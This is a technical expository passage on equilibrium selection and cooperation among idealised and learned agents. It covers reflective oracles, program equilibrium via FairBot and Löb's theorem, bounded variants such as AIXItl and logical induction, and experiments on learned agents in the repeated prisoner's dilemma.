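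Even a perfect cooperative oracle can only choose among consistent outcomes. Suppose a mirror agent, which cooperates with the same probability as its opponent, meets an agent that cooperates with a probability 0.01 lower than its opponent's, or 0 if that would be negative. The only consistent outcome is mutual defection. Garrabrant left the series on cooperative oracles unfinished because a coauthor planned a more formal paper, and later had no intention of returning to the subject.

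### Correlated oracles

Two reflective oracles can't generally be averaged into a third. For a program that outputs whatever the oracle reports to be likelier, the oracle can answer yes only with probability 0, 1/2 or 1. As a result, a small change to a program can make an oracle's answers jump. *A correlated analogue of reflective oracles* proposes a version that avoids this problem by drawing a complete table of answers at random. Each answer must be correct given that the draw produced it.

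In the game with A and B, a single coin toss could choose between a table that leads both agents to A and one that leads both to B. An agent whose answer is A can infer that the other got A as well, so A is its best response. Each agent would get 1.5 on average, compared with 2/3 in the equilibrium where they randomise separately.

The post proves that these distributions over tables exist for any finite set of programs that provably halt, provided no query depends on its own answer. Any average of two such distributions is also such a distribution, and in a game these distributions correspond exactly to the correlated equilibria. Approximate correlated equilibria can be found in time polynomial in the size of the game, and the post conjectures that the same is true of approximate versions of these oracles.

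This makes the set of equilibria easier to work with, but larger. It doesn't determine which equilibrium to choose, and in a prisoner's dilemma played once, the only correlated equilibrium is still mutual defection.

### Programs that read each other's code

Cooperation in a single round becomes possible if each player submits a program to play on its behalf and each program can read the other's code before acting. The game theorist Moshe Tennenholtz studied this setting in 2004. Two programs are in a program equilibrium if neither player would gain by submitting a different program.

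Tennenholtz's example is a program that cooperates if the opponent's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. If both players submit it, each earns 2. If only one does, the other faces defection and earns at most 1. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) traces the idea to work by Preston McAfee and J. V. Howard in the 1980s.

This kind of cooperation is very brittle. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, points out that adding a comment to one program's code, or writing one program in C++ and the other in Python, is enough to make both defect. Reading each other's code doesn't determine which equilibrium the programs reach either. Two programs that always defect are also in equilibrium, and Tennenholtz proved a folk theorem for program games that allows a wide range of other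 outcomes.

### FairBot and Löb's theorem

Barasz and colleagues replace the test for identical code with a search for a proof. Their program FairBot looks for a proof in Peano arithmetic (a standard formal system) that its opponent will cooperate with it. FairBot cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. If Peano arithmetic proves only true statements, no opponent can defect while FairBot cooperates. An opponent therefore earns at most 2, the payoff when both cooperate.

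Two FairBots cooperate when they meet. Each seems to be waiting for the other to commit first, so we might expect both searches to fail, and Critch reports that dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists all got this wrong at first. The FairBots cooperate because of Löb's theorem, which Martin Löb proved in 1955. It states that if Peano arithmetic proves $\Box\varphi\to\varphi$, then it proves $\varphi$, where $\Box\varphi$ means "Peano arithmetic proves $\varphi$".

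To see why, construct a sentence $L$ that is provably equivalent to $\Box L\to\varphi$. If Peano arithmetic proved $L$, it would also prove $\Box L$, and the two together give $\varphi$. Peano arithmetic can formalize this argument, so it proves $\Box L\to\Box\varphi$. Combining this with $\Box\varphi\to\varphi$ gives $\Box L\to\varphi$, which is equivalent to $L$. So Peano arithmetic proves $L$, and hence $\Box L$ and $\varphi$.

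Now take two FairBots whose code may differ. Let $A$ be the statement that the first cooperates with the second, and $B$ the statement that the second cooperates with the first. Peano arithmetic proves each of the following:

1. $\Box A\to B$ and $\Box B\to A$, because each program cooperates if it finds a proof that the other will.
2. $(\Box A\wedge\Box B)\to(A\wedge B)$, by combining the two implications.
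3. $\Box(A\wedge B)\to(\Box A\wedge\Box B)$, because a proof of both statements yields a proof of each.
4. $\Box(A\wedge B)\to(A\wedge B)$, from steps 2 and 3.
5. $A\wedge B$, by Löb's theorem.

So the proofs exist, both searches find them, and both programs cooperate. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) gives a shorter version of this argument for identical programs, where a single statement replaces $A$ and $B$.

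The outcome depends on what the programs try to prove. Suppose a program instead defects if it finds a proof that its opponent will defect, and otherwise cooperates. The same argument, with defection in place of cooperation, shows that two such programs defect against each other. FairBot's design in effect selects the good equilibrium by making cooperation the action that requires a proof.

FairBot also cooperates with a program that cooperates unconditionally, earning 2 when it could earn 3. Barasz and colleagues therefore define PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it also finds a proof that its opponent would defect against an unconditional defector. PrudentBot searches for this second proof in Peano arithmetic plus the axiom that Peano arithmetic is consistent. It needs the extra axiom because FairBot defects when Peano arithmetic contains no proof that its opponent cooperates, and Peano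 arithmetic can't prove that no such proof exists. Barasz and colleagues still found several obstacles to defining a best program of this kind.

### Limited proofs and simulations

The original FairBot can't run on a computer, because a search for a proof that doesn't exist would never end. Critch studies a version that checks only proofs of up to $k$ characters and defects if it finds none. Two copies defect against each other when $k$ is small. Critch proves a form of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length, which implies that the copies cooperate once $k$ is large enough.

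A proof about the search must fit within the search's own length limit, $k$. This is possible partly because $k$ can be written in about $\log_2 k$ binary digits, or 20 for a limit of a million characters. The result also covers pairs of different programs with different limits, provided both limits are large enough and each program allows for the length of its opponent's code. According to *Math for AI safety* (2026), Duclaux and colleagues have verified this kind of cooperation by computer.

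*Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) uses simulation instead of proof. Its program, $\varepsilon$-grounded FairBot, cooperates with a small probability $\varepsilon$. Otherwise it simulates its opponent playing against it and copies the opponent's action. When two of these programs play each other, they start a chain of simulations, but each program in the chain has probability $\varepsilon$ of cooperating without simulating further. The chain therefore ends with probability 1, and every earlier program copies the cooperation. With $\varepsilon=0.01$, the chain has 100 programs on average.

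If an opponent cooperates with probability $q$, this program cooperates with probability $\varepsilon+(1-\varepsilon)q$, so the opponent earns

$$1+2\big(\varepsilon+(1-\varepsilon)q\big)-q\;=\;1+2\varepsilon+(1-2\varepsilon)\,q .$$

For $\varepsilon$ below 1/2, this is highest when $q=1$, where the opponent earns 2. With $\varepsilon=0.01$, always defecting earns 1.02. Oesterheld compares the program to tit for tat, which also starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent, but over rounds instead of levels of simulation. The probability $1-\varepsilon$ of going one level deeper corresponds to the discount factor, and both strategies need that number to be at least 1/2.

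| Program | Against a rewritten copy | Against an unconditional cooperator | Against an unconditional defector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tennenholtz's program | Defects | Defects | Defects |
| FairBot | Cooperates | Cooperates | Defects |
| PrudentBot | Cooperates | Defects | Defects |
| $\varepsilon$-grounded FairBot | Cooperates | Cooperates | Cooperates with probability $\varepsilon$ |

*A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) shows that programs that use proofs can also cooperate with programs that use simulation. Löb's theorem applies because the $\varepsilon$-grounded program is certain to cooperate if FairBot does, either outright or by copying FairBot.

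Simulation has its own weaknesses. *A failed solution to open-source game theory* mentions that it can take a long time to run. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, note that Oesterheld's program doesn't generally work with three or more players. If each program simulates two others, the number of simulations can nearly double at each level, and with a small $\varepsilon$ they may never all stop. Cooper and colleagues propose a more general program, but also prove that programs of this type can't achieve every outcome in Tennenholtz's folk theorem unless they share a source of randomness, much as agents with reflective oracles need the same oracle.

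### Why a learning agent can't simply do the same

A universal agent that learns from behaviour usually has no access to its opponent's code, so it can't compare the code with its own, prove anything about it or run it. After a million rounds of cooperation it may be almost certain that the opponent will cooperate again, but FairBot cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent will.

Replacing the proof with a confident prediction brings back the problem of equilibrium selection. Suppose two agents each cooperate if a shared reflective oracle reports that the other will cooperate with probability above 0.9. The oracle can correctly answer yes about both agents, in which case both cooperate, or no about both, in which case both defect. Löb's theorem rules out mutual defection between FairBots, but not between these agents. *Prediction Based Robust Cooperation* describes this as a drawback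 of moving from proofs to probabilistic predictions, which also removed some of the obstacles Löb's theorem creates for agents that want to trust their own reasoning.

Knowing the code wouldn't be enough either. A universal agent chooses the action that is best according to its current beliefs, so in a single prisoner's dilemma with known rules it defects even against FairBot, unless it treats its own choice as evidence about the other's. FairBot can cooperate because its player has committed to a rule that the opponent can inspect, and a player choosing which program to submit has a reason to submit that rule. This commitment works only if players must run the program they show, because otherwise the opponent's proof or simulation may be about the wrong program.

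Agents that cannot read each other's code can partly make up for this by playing repeatedly, since they can reward cooperation and punish defection in later rounds. Meulemans and colleagues describe another approach, in which such agents learn from behaviour how similar they are. In both cases the outcome depends on the agents' priors, whereas two FairBots will cooperate the first time they meet if they can search through enough proofs.

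## What survives when computation is limited?

Two FairBots with limited computing power can cooperate because each only has to find one proof. A universal agent has to weigh every program that could explain its experience, and the convergence theorems for several such agents also assume they have access to an oracle that no program can compute. An agent with limited time and memory has to leave out some hypotheses or settle for weaker guarantees.

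### AIXI with limits on time and length

Hutter's computable version of AIXI, called AIXItl, considers only programs of at most $l$ bits and runs each for at most $t$ steps per action. Each program outputs an action and an estimate of the reward it will earn. An inflated estimate could lead AIXItl to choose a bad action, so it first searches through proofs of limited length and keeps only programs that provably never overestimate their own value. At each step it runs all the remaining programs and takes the action with the highest estimate. Hutter proved that no agent within the same limits achieves a higher estimate, provided that a short enough proof shows the agent never overestimates its own value.

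The number of possible programs doubles with each extra bit of length, so AIXItl needs about $t\cdot2^l$ steps per action. With $l=20$ and $t=1{,}000$, that is about a billion steps, although 20 bits is less than three characters of ordinary text. With $l=100$ and the same $t$, it is about $10^{33}$ steps.

When two AIXItl agents with the same limits play matching pennies, neither can simulate the other's next move. The simulation takes about $t\cdot2^l$ steps, but each agent stops every program on its list after $t$ steps. Raising $t$ for both agents doesn't help, because the opponent's running time rises in proportion. The simulation does fit within the length limit once $l$ is reasonably large, because AIXItl's code is short.

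A faster program may still happen to produce the same moves as the opponent, for example if the opponent always shows heads. An agent whose time limit is $2^l$ times larger could also simulate the smaller agent. But two AIXItl agents with the same limits are in the same position as two AIXIs, because each needs more computing power than any program it considers.

### A reflective oracle for a finite list of programs

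A reflective oracle becomes computable if it only has to answer queries about a finite set of programs. Its answers are then an equilibrium of the finite game that Fallenstein and colleagues constructed. We can get a suitable set of queries by taking all programs of up to $l$ bits, stopping each after $t$ steps, counting a query as one step, and answering no to any query outside the set.

The resulting game is enormous. With $l=20$ there are about 2.1 million programs. Restricting thresholds to multiples of 1/1024 gives about 2.1 billion queries. A program that runs for 1,000 steps can make up to 1,000 calls, so Fallenstein and colleagues' formula $n(2B+1)$ gives a game with about four trillion players. Finding an equilibrium is also PPAD-complete in general, which computer scientists take as evidence that no algorithm solves the problem quickly in every case.

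In return, the agents can play an equilibrium while both stay within the same computational limits, which two AIXItl agents cannot do. They can because each needs only one short oracle query to choose between two actions. The game has to be much simpler than the computers that play it, and nearly all the computing goes into the oracle's answers rather than the agents' decisions.

The program that computes the oracle must exceed the limits or come close to them. Otherwise, a program within the limits could compute the oracle's answer about its own behavior and do the opposite. The agents' hypotheses therefore describe an opponent that gets each oracle answer in a single step, while the real computer needs vastly more. The agents can predict each other's choices, but they can't model the computation that produces them. They also have to compute the same oracle, which they will if they run the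 same equilibrium-finding program.

Learning can be slow even if the oracle answers instantly. *Reflective variants of Solomonoff induction and AIXI* (Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor, 2015) gives a simple program for a Solomonoff predictor that uses a reflective oracle. The program draws a hypothesis from the prior and computes the probability $p$ that the hypothesis gives the data so far. It keeps the hypothesis with probability $p$ and otherwise starts again. It then uses the hypothesis it kept to predict the next symbol, which gives each symbol exactly the right probability. But after 100 tosses of a fair coin, every hypothesis that fits well gives the data a probability of about $2^{-100}$, so the program typically needs around $10^{30}$ draws to make one prediction.

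### Time limits that grow with the problem

A fixed list is awkward for an agent whose history keeps growing. The post *resource limited reflective oracles* instead lets the time limit depend on the size $n$ of the problem. It first explains why limiting each program's own running time isn't enough. A program could simulate a long computation for $n$ steps and, if the computation hasn't finished, query the oracle about the same program with size $2n$. Every program in this chain stays within its own limit, but if the first one simulates 1,000 steps, the one after 20 doublings simulates about a billion. Because the chain can continue until the computation finishes, the oracle would have to output the result of every computation that halts.

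To fix this, the post requires that the size never increase along a chain of queries. Each query then depends on only finitely many programs, and an equilibrium among them gives the answer.

Even this oracle is powerful. Suppose we want to know whether any 30-bit key opens a certain lock. We write a program that tries one key at random. If some key works, the program succeeds with probability at least $2^{-30}$, so a single query with the threshold $2^{-31}$ is enough to find out whether one does. An ordinary search might have to try a billion keys. The post also sketches a proof that the oracle can help solve any problem that needs little memory, however long it takes. The proof uses a chain of short programs, each of which advances the computation a little and passes its result to the next in a query. Computing the oracle must therefore be at least as hard as solving any of these problems.

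The post describes its results as about two hours' work. A commenter found the proof about memory unclear. The same commenter found the argument that the oracle exists not rigorous, but expected it to work. According to the post, a version of AIXItl with this oracle is likely possible, but the post does not construct one.

### What limit-computability means in practice

The alternative is to approximate the full reflective oracle. Some reflective oracles are limit-computable, and Wyeth and Hutter point out that nobody has shown that exactly optimal AIXI is. But a program can approximate these oracles only to what Wyeth and colleagues call "arbitrary but unknown precision", so an agent can't tell when the provisional answers are good enough to use.

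Two agents can also hold different approximations at the same time. Suppose two agents each earn 2 if both choose A, 1 if both choose B, and nothing if their choices differ. They run the same search for an oracle, but agent 1 has a faster computer. Under agent 2's provisional answers, both agents would choose A, so agent 2 chooses A. Agent 1's search has gone further and rejected those answers because they were wrong about an unrelated program. Under its new answers, both agents would choose B, so agent 1 chooses B. Each choice is correct given that agent's own answers, but both agents earn nothing. They could avoid this by agreeing to stop the search at the same stage, but they might then share wrong answers.

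Running the search longer before each move may not be enough either. The answer to any fixed query converges, but the agent faces a new query each round because the history has grown. Nothing guarantees that its error in round $t$ shrinks as $t$ grows. The convergence theorems apply to the policies that the approximations eventually approach, not to agents that act on provisional answers.

### Prices for mathematical statements

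If agent 1 has agent 2's code and the history, it has enough information to determine agent 2's next move, or at least the move's probabilities. But this is a mathematical problem that agent 1 may not have time to solve. In their work on reflective Solomonoff induction, Fallenstein and colleagues conclude that real systems will need to handle uncertainty about mathematical facts when they predict other predictors.

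Logical induction, which Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen, Critch, Soares and Taylor published in 2016, is a computable way to handle such uncertainty. It treats probabilities as prices in a market. A share in a mathematical statement pays 1 if the statement is true and 0 if false, so a price of 0.7 means a probability of 70 per cent. The traders are programs, and every efficiently computable trading strategy eventually joins the market. Each day, the algorithm searches for prices at which the traders active so far can together make at most a tiny profit. Such prices exist by Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, because each trader's orders must be a continuous function of the prices.

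As a result, no efficient trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. If the prices never came to reflect a pattern that an efficient program could recognise, some trader would profit from it forever, so the prices must eventually reflect the pattern. This often happens long before anyone could prove the individual statements.

This includes patterns that involve the prices themselves. An example is the statement "the price of this statement on day $n$ is below 0.8", with one such statement for each day $n$. If the price were clearly below 0.8, the statement would be true and traders would profit by buying. If it were clearly above 0.8, the statement would be false and they would profit by selling. The price therefore approaches 0.8 as $n$ grows, and stays so close that traders can't profit by predicting which side of 0.8 it will fall on. If the fraction of these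 statements that are true converges, it converges to 80 per cent.

A reflective oracle deals with a self-defeating program by tossing a coin. Logical induction gets a similar result from a deterministic program, because its prices only have to look random to traders with limited computing time. But the diagonal argument still applies, because an opponent with enough time to compute the exact price of "agent 2 shows heads" can always show the side that the price implies is less likely. The price will approach 1/2, but an agent that shows whichever side the price implies is more likely will lose every round.

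Logical induction is far too slow for practical use, and its guarantees mostly concern the long run. Agents with a reflective oracle converge to equilibrium, but no established theorem shows the same for agents using logical induction. A related result from 1997 suggests what to expect. Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra proved that if players make calibrated forecasts of each other and play best responses to them, the long-run frequencies of their actions approach the correlated equilibria of a single round, which in the prisoner's dilemma means that both players defect.

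Caspar Oesterheld, Abram Demski and Vincent Conitzer proposed a more permissive theory in 2023. Their agents repeatedly test every efficiently computable rule for choosing actions and follow the rules that deliver their predicted rewards. The theory's folk theorem shows that such agents, like patient players in a repeated game, can converge to many different outcomes, but it doesn't determine which one they will reach.

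### Hypotheses about only part of the world

A trader can profit from a single pattern in the data without predicting the rest, whereas a Bayesian hypothesis has to predict all of it. Solomonoff's mixture can therefore fail to learn that every second symbol copies the one before if the other symbols are uncomputable. *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (2026) examines whether a predictor with a reflective oracle can compete with a strategy that predicts only part of the data.

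It can, because a program with the oracle can fill the gaps with the predictor's own forecasts. Let $\xi$ be the predictor's mixture and let $q$ be a strategy that makes forecasts only at the steps in a set $S$. Define a hypothesis $\nu$ that uses $q$ at those steps and $\xi$ at all others. A program with the oracle can compute $\nu$, so $\nu$ has some positive weight $w$ in the mixture. In the ratio of $\nu$ to $\xi$ the forecasts outside $S$ cancel, and dominance gives

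$$\sum_{t\in S}\log_2\frac{q(x_t\mid x_{<t})}{\xi(x_t\mid x_{<t})}\le\log_2\frac1w .$$

In the copying example, $q$ gives each copy probability 1, so the predictor's total loss on the copies is at most $\log_2(1/w)$ bits, whatever produces the other symbols.

*Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* also constructs a predictor whose forecasts are enough to compute exactly the hypotheses in its class. A sufficiently good predictor can therefore replace the oracle, but it is just as uncomputable.

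Vanessa Kosoy's incomplete models are hypotheses that can describe a source only partially. Each is a set of probability distributions, such as all those in which every second symbol copies the one before. Kosoy proved in 2017 that for any countable list of incomplete models, there is a forecaster whose predictions converge to each model on the list that the true source satisfies. This guarantee is weaker than the merging that Bayesian predictors achieve, but it drops the grain-of-truth assumption, because the forecaster doesn't need a hypothesis that describes the source completely.

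Kosoy and Alexander Appel later developed infra-Bayesianism, a theory of how to make decisions with such beliefs. The agent chooses the policy with the highest worst-case expected reward over all the distributions its beliefs allow. In matching pennies, an agent that knows nothing about its opponent can toss a fair coin and guarantee an expected reward of 1/2, even if the opponent can predict everything except the coin.

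Partial beliefs can also support cooperation. Suppose an agent in the repeated prisoner's dilemma believes only that its opponent will cooperate in any round that follows the agent's own cooperation. Once the agent has cooperated, it can get a payoff of 2 per round by continuing to cooperate. In the worst case, the opponent plays tit for tat from then on, so continuing is at least as good as defecting if $\gamma$ is at least 1/2, as before.

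The agent doesn't need to know why the opponent cooperates or how it would respond to defection, so the opponent can be much too complex to simulate. But an agent that believes only that its opponent may do anything will defect, because defecting guarantees a payoff of at least 1 and cooperating guarantees nothing.

### Learned models that predict their own actions

Real systems learn to predict from data rather than by searching through programs. Meulemans and colleagues suggest their embedded agents as a theoretical model of AI agents built on foundation models, which are large networks trained on broad data to predict what comes next. Given a record of its own interactions, such a network can predict both its next action and the response. Meulemans and colleagues also note that developers usually use the predictive network as a starting point for a policy, which they then improve with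 model-free training on past rewards. An embedded agent instead uses its predictions to plan for a future in which other agents keep changing.

Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, including Meulemans, tested small learned models in the repeated prisoner's dilemma (*Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, 2026). The rewards were those in the earlier table minus 1, so mutual cooperation gave each player 1 and mutual defection gave 0. Each game lasted 100 rounds.

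The learning agents play half their games against each other and half against fixed strategies. A fixed strategy consists of five random probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each possible outcome of the previous round. The learning agents have to infer from an opponent's moves which kind it is.

One of the two training methods, Predictive Policy Improvement, follows the theory of embedded agents fairly closely. A recurrent network with 128 hidden units learns to predict actions, observations and rewards. It starts with 200,000 games between random fixed strategies. To choose an action, the agent uses the network to simulate the next 15 rounds several times, averages the rewards, and adjusts the network's own prediction of what it will do:

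$$\pi(a\mid h)\;\propto\;p(a\mid h)\,\exp\big(\beta\,\hat Q(h,a)\big),\qquad \beta=0.01 .$$

Here $p$ is the self-model and $\hat Q$ is the average simulated reward. If this average is 10 points higher for cooperating than for defecting, the adjustment raises the odds of cooperating by only about 11 per cent. But the agent then plays 20,000 games with the adjusted policy and trains a new network on all the games so far, so the adjustments can accumulate over 30 such phases.

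The other method, Advantage Actor-Critic, is a standard model-free algorithm that directly adjusts the policy to favour actions that led to more reward than expected. Weis and colleagues ran each condition with ten random seeds, and both methods showed the same pattern.

| Training | Result |
|---|---|
| Mixed opponents, whose identity the agent must infer | Cooperation |
| Mixed opponents, whose identity the agent is told | Defection |
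| Only other learning agents | Defection |

### Why the trained agents cooperate

Weis and colleagues explain this result through extortion, which William Press and Freeman Dyson described in 2012. An extorting player makes cooperation worthwhile for its opponent, but keeps a larger share of the reward for itself. Extortion works only on an opponent that adapts.

To test the explanation, Weis and colleagues trained the agents in stages. An agent trained only against fixed strategies learned to identify an opponent and respond well to it within a single game. Its network no longer changed during the game, so it must have adapted by using the game's history, a process called in-context learning. The researchers then froze this agent and trained a new one against it. The new agent learned to extort it, earning about 0.9 with the predictive method and 1.25 with the model-free one.

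Finally, two extorting agents were trained against each other. Each agent's pressure made the other more cooperative, first within games and then, as training continued, from the start of each game. Agents using the predictive method moved towards lasting cooperation, while those using the model-free method cooperated at first but in some runs fell back into defection.

This explains why telling the agents who they face prevents cooperation. They no longer need to adapt during a game, so an opponent gains nothing by trying to influence them. Inferring a partner's behaviour from its moves may also help in games without this conflict. *CooT* trains transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to coordinate with unfamiliar partners in this way.

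### How closely do the trained agents match the theory?

Like embedded agents, the predictive agents have a self-model and use the same network to predict their actions and percepts. Most of the theory's other assumptions hold only approximately or not at all. The games are finite, though Weis and colleagues consider 100 rounds enough for networks this small to behave as if the game were infinite. The agents look 15 rounds ahead and only favour better actions, whereas the theory requires best responses. Their prior doesn't cover every program, and a 128-unit network may not be able to represent an opponent that simulates 15 rounds with a network of the same size.

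To replace the grain of truth, Weis and colleagues define a predictive equilibrium. Let $\theta_i$ be the parameters of agent $i$'s network, and let $\mathbb P(h_i;\theta)$ be the distribution of histories that the agents produce when their networks have parameters $\theta$. The parameters $\theta^*$ are a predictive equilibrium if, for every agent,

$$\theta_i^*\in\arg\min_{\theta_i}\;\mathrm{KL}\big(\mathbb P(h_i;\theta^*)\,\big\|\,p_{\theta_i}(h_i)\big).$$

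KL is the amount by which the expected log loss of the network's predictions exceeds that of the true probabilities. In equilibrium, each network predicts the resulting play as well as any network of its kind could, though its predictions may still be poor. If the predictions are perfect, a predictive equilibrium corresponds to a subjective embedded equilibrium.

Such an equilibrium may not exist for ordinary neural networks, because a small change in the data can make a very different network the best predictor. Weis and colleagues prove that two weaker kinds exist under continuity assumptions. In a local equilibrium, no small change to a network would improve its predictions to first order. In a mixed equilibrium, each agent averages the predictions of many networks. They don't prove that training reaches either kind of equilibrium, or that agents cooperate in one.

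The formula for choosing actions also shows how the agents could get stuck. If a self-model predicts its agent perfectly, then $\pi=p$, which can happen only if all the actions the agent sometimes takes have the same estimated value. An action with probability zero keeps probability zero, however good it is. A network rarely assigns exactly zero, but a very small probability can take many phases to grow.

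These experiments don't test the argument that an agent should treat its own choice as evidence about a copy. The model-free agents, which have no model of their own actions, also learn to cooperate. The agents defect when told that they face another learning agent, although this might seem to make their similarity easier to recognise. The cooperation comes from agents adapting to each other over repeated rounds, and Weis and colleagues did not test them in a single round against an exact copy.
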